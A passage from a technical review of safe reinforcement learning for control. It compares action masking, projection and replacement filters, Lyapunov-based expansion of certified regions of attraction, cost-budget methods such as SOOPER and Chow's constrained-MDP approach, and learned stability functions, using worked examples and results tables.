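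The form of the penalty may be the reason. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty, which indicates that a proposed action was unsafe but not in which direction to change it. An agent with a short list of commands can try another, but a continuous policy learns by small adjustments, which do not change a constant penalty until the proposed action becomes safe. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than constant ones.

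### Newer comparisons

The 2023 masking formula requires the safe commands to form a box, but a box often fits the safe set poorly when safety depends on a combination of commands, as with a quadrotor's rotors. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) extended masking to other convex sets. Their ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance. In their generator mask, the agent picks a point in a cube, and a linear map turns it into a safe action. They compared these masks with random replacement, using PPO and ten training runs per method.

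| | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching a goal around an obstacle** | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| **Quadrotor in a plane** | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| **Quadrotor in three dimensions** | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| **Two-legged walker with a power limit** | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Masking was thus about level with replacement on the quadrotors and far ahead on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the permitted set is not too small. It covered about 70 per cent of all actions in the obstacle task and 25 to 28 per cent on the quadrotors. The walker does not fit this explanation, since its permitted set covers only about 8 per cent. There, replacement substitutes a random action for most proposals early in training, which may be why it did so badly. (The walker's limit concerns battery power, not safety.)

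Projection also looks better with improved training. When Markgraf and colleagues put the filter inside the policy, some TD3 runs failed to converge, but two remedies mitigated this. One adds the squared distance between the proposed action and the projected action to the training loss, which can move proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set. This worked better for steering around obstacles, where the shortest safe path runs along the edge. The other trains a second critic to estimate future penalties, which can move proposals inside the set. It worked better for balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where good actions tend to lie well inside.

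With these remedies, training took 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter outside the policy. Penalties also need tuning. On the pendulum, large penalties considerably worsened the results when the filter was outside the policy.

The advantage of replacement found in 2023 therefore does not hold in general. It disappeared on the quadrotor once masking could use a better-shaped set, and it reversed on two other tasks. How replacement compares with the improved forms of projection is less clear, because Stolz and colleagues did not test projection and Markgraf and colleagues did not test replacement.

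## Expanding a region of attraction from data

Krasowski and colleagues computed their safe sets before learning began. If the model behind such a set is uncertain, the set is small and stays small however much the agent later learns about the machine. A certified region can instead grow as the agent collects data. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation for a fixed controller, and the system never left the controller's true region of attraction during their experiments. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the idea to a policy that changes during learning. New data can then enlarge the certified region both by making the model more certain and by allowing a better policy. A larger region also gives the agent more places to collect data.

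### What must be known beforehand

The 2017 algorithm treats the system as x(t+1) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known model and g is its unknown error. The dynamics have no random disturbances, although measurements of the next state may be noisy. The designer must supply four things:

- *A Lyapunov function V.* The theory takes it as given and does not learn it.
- *An initial policy* that makes the goal asymptotically stable from some small set of states around it. The designer can often derive this policy from h, since most models are accurate near the equilibrium.
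- *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much the dynamics (L_f), the policy (L_π) and the Lyapunov function (L_V) can amplify a change in their inputs.
- *A calibrated statistical model.* After n measurements it gives a prediction μ(x, u) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(x, u). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state must lie within βσ of the prediction for every state, every action and every n at once.

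Without some kind of continuity, the agent could not use data from visited states to draw conclusions about unvisited ones, so the region could never grow.

A Gaussian process can serve as the statistical model. Its kernel k(z, z′) sets how strongly the model errors at two state-action pairs z and z′ are correlated. Suppose that k(z, z) = 1 and that measurement noise has standard deviation s. After one measurement at z₁, the uncertainty at z is given by

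σ(z)² = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + s²).

With s = 0.1, the measurement reduces σ from 1 to 0.44 at a pair whose correlation with z₁ is 0.9, but only to 0.87 at a pair whose correlation is 0.5. The model's uncertainty therefore falls near the data and stays high far from it.

For a Gaussian process, the calibration requirement holds with

β = B + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γₙ is the most information that n measurements could provide about g, and B is an upper bound on the kernel norm of g, which measures its size and roughness. The designer has to know B, which is hard to determine because g is an error that is unknown by definition.

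### Certifying a region with an uncertain model

The true next state is within βσ of the prediction, so its Lyapunov value can exceed the predicted one by at most L_V·βσ. This gives an upper bound on the next value:

U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·βσ(x, u).

The algorithm keeps the tightest bound found so far for each pair, so a pair that passes a test in one round cannot fail it later.

If U(x, π(x)) is below V(x) at every nonzero state in a sublevel set, the Lyapunov theorem applies. No computer can check every state, so the algorithm checks a grid on which each state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At the grid points it requires a larger decrease:

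U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − [L_V·L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V]τ.

The margin accounts for the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a state at most τ away changes V(x) by at most L_Vτ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_πτ, so the next state moves by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ and its Lyapunov value changes by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues follows from these bounds.

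If every grid point in the sublevel set V(x) ≤ c passes the stricter test under a policy π, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls everywhere in that set, and the set lies inside the region of attraction of π.

The margin can make the certified region much smaller than the true region of attraction. For the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with the controller u = −0.7x clipped at 0.5 and V(x) = |x|, the constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so the margin is 3.04τ. The true region extends to |x| = 2.5, but even with an exact model, a grid with τ = 0.1 certifies only |x| < 0.98. The limit rises to 1.74 with τ = 0.05 and to 2.35 with τ = 0.01.

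The test also fails close to the goal, where V can decrease only slightly. With τ = 0.01, the controller halves the state but still fails the test wherever |x| is below about 0.06. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the initial policy passes the test inside its own safe set.

Model uncertainty shrinks the certified region further, but data can expand it again. With the earlier uncertainty about the growth factor (between 1.1 and 1.3), the certified region ended at 1.67, even without a grid margin. If measurements inside this region narrow the range to between 1.18 and 1.22, the region extends to 2.27, although the agent has never been beyond 1.67.

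In each round, the idealised algorithm searches over all policies with Lipschitz constant L_π for the one that passes the test on the largest sublevel set, which becomes the certified region. By Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region in every round lies inside the true region of attraction of that round's policy.

### One set for the policy, another for exploration

The algorithm uses two sets of state-action pairs. The descent set contains the pairs that pass the stricter test, and a policy is certified only if its action at every grid point in the region belongs to this set. The exploration set contains the pairs that start in the certified region and are sure to end in it, which means that U(x, u) ≤ c. An exploratory action may raise V, provided that the current policy can still return to the goal from the next state.

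Suppose again that the growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and that the certified region is |x| ≤ 1.6. Leaving out the grid margin, the permitted actions are:

| State | Actions in the descent set | Actions in the exploration set |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0.5** | Below −0.15 | All, from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| **x = 1.5** | Below −0.45 | −0.5 to −0.35 |

At x = 0.5, the agent may try a push of +0.5, which takes the state to between 1.05 and 1.15. This more than doubles V, so the certified policy could not use that action. The action is still safe as an experiment because the controller can bring the state back.

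Inside the certified region, every pair in the descent set is also in the exploration set, since a next value below V(x) is also below c. But the descent set can include pairs at states outside the region, where the agent is not yet allowed to go. The region expands when enough of these pairs pass the test to fill a larger sublevel set.

The method therefore limits which policies the optimiser may return and, like a safety filter, checks each exploratory action.

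### Choosing the next experiment

Once it has a policy and a certified region, the algorithm selects the state-action pair in the exploration set with the widest confidence interval for the next Lyapunov value. It drives the system to that state, applies the action, and adds the measured result to the model. Then it computes a new policy and region. The current policy serves as the backup and takes over whenever an exploratory action might move the system out of the region.

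Other exploration strategies would also be safe as long as they stay within the exploration set. Choosing the most uncertain pair is what allows Berkenkamp and colleagues to prove in Theorem 4 that exploration eventually succeeds. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following hold:

- In every round, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No action in the exploration set takes the system out of that region of attraction.
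- After a finite number of measurements n*, the exploration set contains every pair that an oracle with accuracy ε could have reached safely. It never contains a pair beyond the reach of a perfectly accurate oracle.

The paper defines full exploration using an oracle, an imaginary algorithm that starts from the same initial safe set and learns the next Lyapunov value of any pair in its current safe set to within ε. The oracle also chooses the best policy in each round. But it must use the same Lyapunov function, grid, Lipschitz constants and class of policies as the real algorithm, and it may not leave its safe set to learn more.

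Full exploration can therefore miss part of the region of attraction. In the example with τ = 0.01, even a perfectly accurate oracle stops at about |x| = 2.06. In the proof, the algorithm and the oracle both extend their sets from one grid point to the next using only the Lipschitz constants. Beyond 2.06, V decreases too little to cover both the margin and the step to the next grid point. A Lyapunov function whose sublevel sets fit the region poorly would leave out more of it.

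The number of measurements n* is the smallest n for which

n / (β²γₙ) ≥ C·q·L_V²(R + 1) / ε²,

where q is the number of state variables, R is the number of state-action pairs the oracle can reach, and C depends only on the measurement noise. (The theorem as printed has L_V² in the denominator, but the proof puts it in the numerator.) The proof rests on a count. While the exploration set stays the same, repeated measurements at its most uncertain pairs must eventually narrow all its intervals to below ε. At that point the algorithm knows as much as the oracle, so if the oracle could expand the set, the algorithm can too. It can do so at most R times, because each expansion adds at least one pair.

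### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to right it once it leans beyond a certain angle. Their prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy was the best one for this model, but it pushed the simulated pendulum too weakly, so it performed poorly and had only a small region of attraction.

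The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. A Gaussian process estimated the errors in the prior model, and the Lyapunov function was an estimated cost-to-go. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction of the new policy. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy controlled it far better than the initial one.

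### From the theorems to the experiment

The idealised algorithm searches for the policy with the largest certified region, which is intractable and ignores performance. The practical version instead adjusts the policy network by gradient descent to reduce its estimated long-term cost, with a penalty on state-action pairs that fail or barely pass the descent test. It then computes the largest sublevel set that passes the test under the finished policy. The optimisation does not weaken the safety guarantee, because this check comes after it. If the new region is smaller, the agent can return to the previous policy. But the guarantee of full exploration no longer holds.

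The experiment also fixed β at 2, because Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the formula for it too conservative for efficient learning. This weakens the safety guarantee. Theorem 2 needs the confidence bound to hold at all states together, but with β fixed at 2 it holds with high probability only at each state separately. A normally distributed error stays within two standard deviations about 95 per cent of the time. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent, all of them would stay within that limit only about 1 per cent of the time. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the true probability is much higher, but it is unknown. The absence of falls is therefore an experimental result for one simulated machine, and the theorem's δ does not apply to it.

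It can also be difficult to reach the state chosen for the next experiment, because the backup policy only drives the system towards the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent can reach every state in the certified region, but they acknowledge that unreachable states limit any real exploration scheme.

The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger machines. In the one-dimensional example, covering the states from −2.5 to 2.5 with τ = 0.01 takes 250 grid points. With the same range and τ, two state variables take 250,000 points and four take a trillion. The number grows this fast partly because the paper measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so the spacing must become finer as coordinates are added. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid, and point out that the check need not run in real time because the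 agent can keep using an older certified policy for as long as necessary.

Three recent papers change different parts of this design. They guarantee that the system respects limits on its state or its total cost, but none proves that it converges to a goal state, so they need less stability theory.

### Exploring along a single trajectory

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove the need to reach a chosen state exactly. Their agent learns from a single run, without resets, on a system with bounded random disturbances. It keeps the set of all dynamics models consistent with the Gaussian process's confidence bounds.

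The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Under every plausible model, the plan must respect the limits and end in a known safe set. Under at least one of these models, it must also pass through a state-action pair where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the system stays close to the predicted path when the agent carries out the plan, the agent collects the informative measurement it planned for. If the system deviates substantially, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the measurements taken there are informative.

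How large a deviation must be depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the system under its policy. If the model's error is at most ε at each step and the disturbance at most w, the real and predicted paths differ after h steps by at most

(ε + w)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

With L = 1.2, the sum in the second bracket is 26 after 10 steps and about 1,180 after 30. Long plans therefore have much weaker guarantees or need much more data, unless the policy brings neighbouring trajectories closer together.

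The paper proves that with high probability the agent never breaks a limit, and that exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then the agent can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to its initial safe policies through a continuous chain of safe policies. It cannot discover a safe policy that it could reach only by trying unsafe ones.

An agent with a particular task does not need to explore everything, so Prajapat and colleagues also propose SageDynX, an algorithm that learns only what the task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward that its best safe plan can guarantee. Exploration stops when the two are so close that more data could bring little improvement. Until then, the agent makes a new plan after each informative measurement. Each plan includes a way back to the safe set, but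 the agent rarely has to use it.

They tested SageDynX on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In one, a drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. The other used a racing car with four state variables. They measured regret as the accumulated difference in position from an agent that knows the dynamics exactly. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored for the first 500 steps (1,000 for the car) before attempting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

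The method does not use a grid over the states or require a Lyapunov function to decrease along the plan. But it still needs an initial safe set that is invariant under a known policy for every plausible model, and within which the system can move from any state to any other in a limited time. Prajapat and colleagues suggest building this set from a Lyapunov function shared by sampled models. The Lyapunov function is optional and only defines where plans end, as in a predictive safety filter.

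### A cautious policy and a cost budget

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do not use a Lyapunov function. They criticise the 2017 method for requiring a manual reset of the system at every time step and a grid over the states. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a safe but poorly performing prior policy, which the designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a budget d. For example, the cost could be the number of steps that a car spends touching an obstacle.

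Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16.

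The cautious estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty. This penalty shrinks as the agent gathers data, so the agent can take actions that the prior policy would have overruled earlier. The permitted set grows, as in the 2017 method, but the algorithm never computes it explicitly. Whether the algorithm permits an action in a given state also depends on the remaining budget.

The agent improves its policy in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from that point, so it benefits from avoiding the takeover only when it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will expand the permitted set.

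Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget in expectation, and that the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy tends to zero over many episodes. The proofs rely on the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The safety guarantee is weaker than staying inside a region of attraction, because a policy within the budget can still occasionally enter a dangerous state.

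SOOPER can handle larger problems than the 2017 method. In the experiments, it used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with incorrect dynamics. It also did so on a task where the agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel images, and on one where the prior policy came from two million recorded transitions. The baselines included methods without a safety guarantee during learning, and no baseline that met the constraints clearly outperformed SOOPER.

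The algorithm also learned on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. In five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget during learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. This is stronger practical evidence than results from a simulated pendulum. However, the theorem assumes that the uncertainty estimate is calibrated, which disagreement among neural networks does not ensure. The method also requires the car to return to a starting position after each episode.

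### How far can safe exploration go?

The 2017 oracle depends on a particular Lyapunov function, so it does not give the largest region that any method of safe exploration could reach. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) define such a limit without a Lyapunov function in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their uncertain model lists every possible next state for each state-action pair. A feasible zone works like the verified actions of Krasowski and colleagues, in that every possible next state from a state-action pair in the zone is within the safety limits and has at least one action in the zone.

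Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects the true next state for every pair in the zone, and removes possibilities elsewhere that would contradict these data, given a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example has observed that the action −0.5 takes the state from 2.0 to 1.9. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.6, the same action at 2.1 must lead to a state between 1.74 and 2.06, so it certainly lowers the state. If the designer assumes a constant of 3, the range is 1.6 to 2.2, and this observation alone does not show that the action is safe for a zone ending at 2.1.

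Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that the model never becomes less certain. The process reaches what the paper calls an equilibrium when neither changes any more. With finitely many states and actions, this takes a finite number of rounds. The zone at equilibrium can still be smaller than the largest zone under the true dynamics, because data from inside the zone may not determine the dynamics outside it.

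The experiments had no constraint violations, but the size of the zone varied greatly. On a double integrator, a simple system with a position and a velocity, SEE found the whole of the largest feasible zone in 8 rounds when it knew the true Lipschitz constant of 1.73. Overestimating the constant by about 16 per cent was enough to stop exploration almost immediately:

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the largest feasible zone found |
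|---|---|---|
| **1.73** | 8 | 100% |
| **1.90** | 10 | 100% |
| **2.00** | 2 | 1.1% |
| **2.50** | 1 | 0.8% |

These runs assumed that the agent knew the exact dynamics in a small area around the equilibrium. Without this knowledge, it found only 0.04 per cent of the zone. On a pendulum, SEE found 52 per cent in 14 rounds, but raising the assumed constant from 3 to 4 reduced this to 9 per cent. On a simulated unicycle with three state variables, which had to avoid an obstacle, it found 96 per cent in 10 rounds without knowing the exact dynamics anywhere.

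Since the true constant is rarely known, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress. If the estimate falls below the true value, however, the algorithm may remove the real next state from its model and could then certify an unsafe action. Yang and colleagues also describe a statistical method for estimating the constant from data, but the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

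SEE needs no Lyapunov function, but it retains two practical problems of the 2017 method. It assumes that the agent can start an experiment from any state, and it works on a grid. Removing every impossible transition is as hard as a well-known intractable problem in graph theory, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that may leave some in place. Even with this test, the worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The double integrator already has 6,355 pairs, and doubling the grid resolution in each of its two state variables would multiply the worst-case computation by about 64, even if the number of possible next states per pair stayed the same.

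## Lyapunov functions built from a cost limit

SOOPER keeps the expected total cost of an episode within a budget. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already enforced this kind of budget with what they call a Lyapunov function. The name is misleading for readers from control theory, where a Lyapunov function conventionally proves that the state converges to a goal. Their function proves that a policy's expected cost stays within the budget, wherever the state goes.

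### One limit for the whole run

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost to the usual reward. Each state x has a cost d(x) of zero or more, such as 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. Let D_π(x) be the expected total safety cost from state x onwards under policy π. With a starting state x₀ and a limit d₀, the task is to

maximise the expected return, subject to D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, for example because of a time-out.

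The standard approach, the Lagrangian method, subtracts a multiple of the safety cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple until the policy meets the limit. The final policy is then safe, but the policies the agent tries during training may exceed the limit. A cruder approach divides the limit evenly over the steps. If a run can last 200 steps and the limit is 5, the expected cost of each step must be at most 0.025. Every policy that obeys this rule is safe, but the agent can't offset a higher expected cost at one step with a lower one at another.

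### One constraint per state

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy B that already respects the limit. If B does not use the whole budget, an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 distributes the remainder among the states. They define

L(x) = the expected total of d + ε from x onwards under B,

with L = 0 at the end of the run, and choose ε so that L(x₀) ≤ d₀. L(x) then serves as a spending allowance for the rest of the run. A new policy π is permitted if, in every state,

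d(x) + E_π[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where x′ is the next state. The present cost plus the average allowance at the next state must not exceed the allowance here. Since L stays fixed while the algorithm looks for a better policy, each constraint is linear in the action probabilities. The baseline satisfies it with ε(x) to spare.

To see why such a policy respects the limit, apply the inequality at the first state, then at the second, and so on:

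L(x₀) ≥ E[d(x₀)] + E[L(x₁)] ≥ E[d(x₀) + d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ …

L is zero at the end of the run, so only the expected total cost, D_π(x₀), remains on the right. Therefore D_π(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a delivery robot crosses room 1 and then room 2. In each room it can take the aisle, where it never collides, or a shortcut, where it collides 10 per cent of the time. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is an expected cost of 0.1 per trip. The cost depends on the action as well as the state, but this doesn't affect the proof. If the robot takes the shortcuts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its expected cost is 0.1p₁ + 0.1p₂, so it stays within the limit exactly when p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

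The baseline always takes the aisle, which leaves the whole budget of 0.1 to distribute. With an even split, ε is 0.05 in each room, so L is 0.1 in room 1 and 0.05 in room 2. The constraints are

- room 1: 0.1p₁ + 0.05 ≤ 0.1, so p₁ ≤ 0.5;
- room 2: 0.1p₂ ≤ 0.05, so p₂ ≤ 0.5.

The robot can now check each room separately. The price is that some safe policies are missing, and which ones depends on the split:

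| Where the spare budget goes | L in room 1 | L in room 2 | Largest p₁ | Largest p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenly to both rooms** | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All to room 1** | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All to room 2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Chow and colleagues describe two ways to choose ε. One divides the spare budget by the baseline's expected number of steps, which gives the even split. The other maximizes the sum of ε over all states, which puts the entire spare budget on the state that the baseline visits least. In the example, the baseline visits the two rooms equally often, so this rule could choose either.

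### Rebuilding the constraints around a new baseline

Suppose the shortcut saves 10 seconds in room 1 and nothing in room 2. Under the even split, the best permitted policy is p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0, which uses 0.05 of the cost limit. Safe policy iteration, the main planning algorithm in the 2018 paper, makes this policy the new baseline and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly between the rooms. The limits on p₁ and p₂ become 0.75 and 0.25, then 0.875 and 0.125, and so on.

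The permitted set therefore changes during learning, and it can shrink in one state while it grows in another. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, new data help enlarge the certified region. Here the limits change only because the baseline changes, since the robot has learned nothing new about the rooms.

If the model is known, every new policy respects the limit and performs at least as well as the one before, but the final policy may still be worse than the best safe one. Suppose the shortcut in room 2 saves 2 seconds. The first update then gives p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, which uses the whole budget, and no later update can change it. This policy saves 6 seconds on average, while always taking the shortcut in room 1 and never in room 2 would save 10. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable ε keeps an optimal policy in the permitted set if the baseline is close enough to that policy. But computing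 this ε requires knowing how far the baseline is from an optimal policy, which the algorithm is still trying to find.

### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, where the agent has to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. Five per cent of its moves go in a random direction, and each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. In the standard setting, obstacles fill 30 per cent of the grid and the cost limit is 5.

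With a known model and obstacle densities from 0 to 50 per cent, safe policy iteration always stayed within the limit and performed well. Dividing the limit evenly over the steps was also safe, but barely improved on the cautious baseline. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. On a larger 60-by-60 grid, safe policy iteration took about 25 minutes (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each). An exact linear program, which finds the best safe policy, took more than two and a half hours.

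In further experiments, the agent had no model and received either its position or an image of the map. Neural networks estimated the expected safety cost and the expected number of remaining steps, and the algorithm used these estimates to compute L with the even split. Another network learned to imitate the action probabilities that satisfied the constraints. Under a limit of either 1 or 5, once these agents found a safe policy, all their later policies were also safe.

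The proof does not cover this result, because errors in the estimates or in the imitation could violate the constraints. The proof also assumes a safe initial baseline, but these agents started from a random one. The experiments therefore show that the agents stayed safe after becoming safe, but not that they were safe throughout learning.

### Correcting the parameters or the action

A robot with continuous commands has infinitely many states, each with its own constraint. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways to handle this, both using linear approximations.

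*Parameter projection* restricts each update of the policy network. It replaces the separate constraints with their average over states that the baseline visits, which makes it nearly the same as constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO makes small updates that must satisfy a linear estimate of the total cost. Chow and colleagues show that their averaged constraint is equivalent to CPO's when the spare budget is split evenly. CPO then differs only in its line search, which shortens an update that goes too far.

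In the two-room example, averaging the constraints gives p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, which is the exact limit and allows the best policy. The average is exact because the robot passes through both rooms under every policy. Usually a new policy changes which states the agent visits, so an average over the states visited under the old policy is reliable only for small updates.

*Action projection* leaves the network's parameters free and corrects each command, like the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. But their layer predicts a safety signal one step ahead, while this one uses an estimate of long-term cost. Let a_B be the baseline's action, and let g be the rate at which the estimated cost rises as the action moves away from a_B. The layer sends the command a that is closest to the learner's proposal and satisfies

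g·(a − a_B) ≤ ε.

If the baseline would drive at 1 m/s and the learner proposes 2 m/s, then with g = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 the robot drives at 1.4 m/s. (The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign where the algebra gives a minus.) This is a safety filter whose limits change with the baseline, with a separate constraint for each state.

Both kinds of projection work with off-policy algorithms, which can reuse old data, while CPO works only with on-policy ones. The experiments used DDPG, which is off-policy, and PPO, which is on-policy.

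### Simulated robots and a real one

The simulated tasks had the following limits:

| Task | What costs 1 | Steps per episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah-Safe** | Each step above the speed limit | 200 | 50 |
| **Point-Circle** | Each step outside a strip | 65 | 7 |
| **Point-Gather** | Each of 8 bombs collected | 15 | 4 (DDPG) or 2 (PPO) |
| **Ant-Gather** | Each of 8 bombs collected | Up to 500 | 10 (DDPG) or 5 (PPO) |

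Over ten random seeds per task, both kinds of projection quickly brought the cost below the limit. The unconstrained agents exceeded it, and the Lagrangian agents tended to hover around it. In many cases action projection learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. The comparison with CPO is indirect, because Chow and colleagues replaced CPO with the PPO version of parameter projection, without the line search. The limit of 10 in Ant-Gather also looks too loose to test anything, because there are only eight bombs and, if each counts once, an agent could collect them all and stay within the limit.

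In a harder simulation, a wheeled robot with noisy sensors had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away without hitting obstacles too hard. The agents with projection reached the goal within the collision budget more often than the others. But every method, including both projection methods, settled at an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit.

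They then tested a real Fetch robot in an office, using a policy trained with action projection. The robot travelled 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks, avoided people and obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. They ran no other policy on the robot, so this test can't show how much the constraints contributed.

The 2019 paper therefore claims only "near-constraint satisfaction". If an update produces an unsafe policy, the algorithm can switch to updates that only reduce the safety cost until the policy recovers. It can also use a stricter limit than the real one. Both precautions are sensible, but the proof still doesn't apply.

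### Failures within the budget

Even a policy that solves the problem exactly can fail. A robot that always takes the shortcut in room 1 stays within its limit but collides on one trip in ten. In HalfCheetah-Safe, the runner may exceed the speed limit on a quarter of its steps. A limit of 5 obstacle steps per run on average also allows a policy that takes 100 such steps in 5 per cent of runs and none in the rest.

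Chow and colleagues show how to limit the probability of failure instead. They add a variable to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a hazardous area, and they assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected cost is then the probability of ever entering, so a limit of 0.01 still allows one run in a hundred to fail.

Only a limit of zero gives safety at every step, apart from events of probability zero. The baseline must then never incur a cost, so there is no spare budget and L is the baseline's expected cost. From a state where L is zero, the agent may only take actions that lead to states where L is also zero, meaning the baseline never fails from them. This is essentially the rule of model predictive shielding, with the baseline as the backup policy.

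A Lyapunov function L built from a cost limit does not imply a region of attraction. The constraint requires L to fall, on average, by at least the safety cost of the current step, so L need not fall where that cost is zero. The 2018 method assumes that every run ends and does not derive this from L.

The 2019 version also discounts future costs. A discounted total can stay finite while the state diverges, as in the earlier example without control, so even an unstable system can satisfy the limit.

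### Learning a function that concerns stability

Other algorithms use data to learn a Lyapunov function in the conventional sense. In Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, a neural network V plays this role beside the usual critic. The target is exponential stability. If V(x) lies between |x|² and 2|x|² and falls by at least 15 per cent at each step, then

|x(t)| ≤ √2 · 0.85^(t/2) · |x(0)|.

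MSACL labels recorded states by whether they meet a bound: after 20 steps, the distance to the goal must be at most 28 per cent of its original value. It trains the Lyapunov function V to fall fast enough along the successful stretches. The policy then gets a bonus when V falls faster than required and a penalty when it doesn't. This changes the objective without restricting the policy, which can still take unsafe actions.

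Zhang and colleagues tested MSACL on six simulated tasks against two standard algorithms (SAC and PPO) and two earlier methods with learned Lyapunov functions (LAC and POLYC). The table shows the number of starts, out of 100, from which the system came within 0.01 of the goal or reference path.

| | MSACL | SAC | PPO | LAC | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Van der Pol oscillator** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
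| **Pendulum** | 98 | 74 | 0 | 78 | 69 |
| **Ducted fan** | 100 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| **Two-link arm** | 100 | 67 | 48 | 100 | 60 |
| **Car following a path** | 99 | 85 | 85 | 17 | 90 |
| **Quadrotor following a path** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the best of five training runs for each algorithm, so they show what a method can achieve but not how reliably. The long sequences seem to matter. On the quadrotor, MSACL always came within 0.01 of the path when it learned from sequences of 15 or 20 steps, but never came within 0.2 when it learned from sequences of five.

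MSACL stores up to a million recorded transitions, but Zhang and colleagues state that it gives no formal stability guarantees for the policy it learns. The policy's success from 100 starting states suggests a large region of attraction but does not certify any part of it.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, seek a guarantee from a finite amount of data. They call a system stable if its expected squared distance from the goal tends to zero. Let c(s) be that squared distance, capped at a maximum C, and let L(s) lie between two fixed multiples of c(s), the larger being α₂. The test records M runs of T steps each under a fixed policy and computes the average of

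L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s)

over all steps, where α₃ is a positive constant. According to the theorem, if this average is at most −ε and the runs are long enough, the policy is stable with a probability that approaches 1 as M grows. "Long enough" means that T is at least [(α₂ + α₃)C/ε]^k, for some k above 1.

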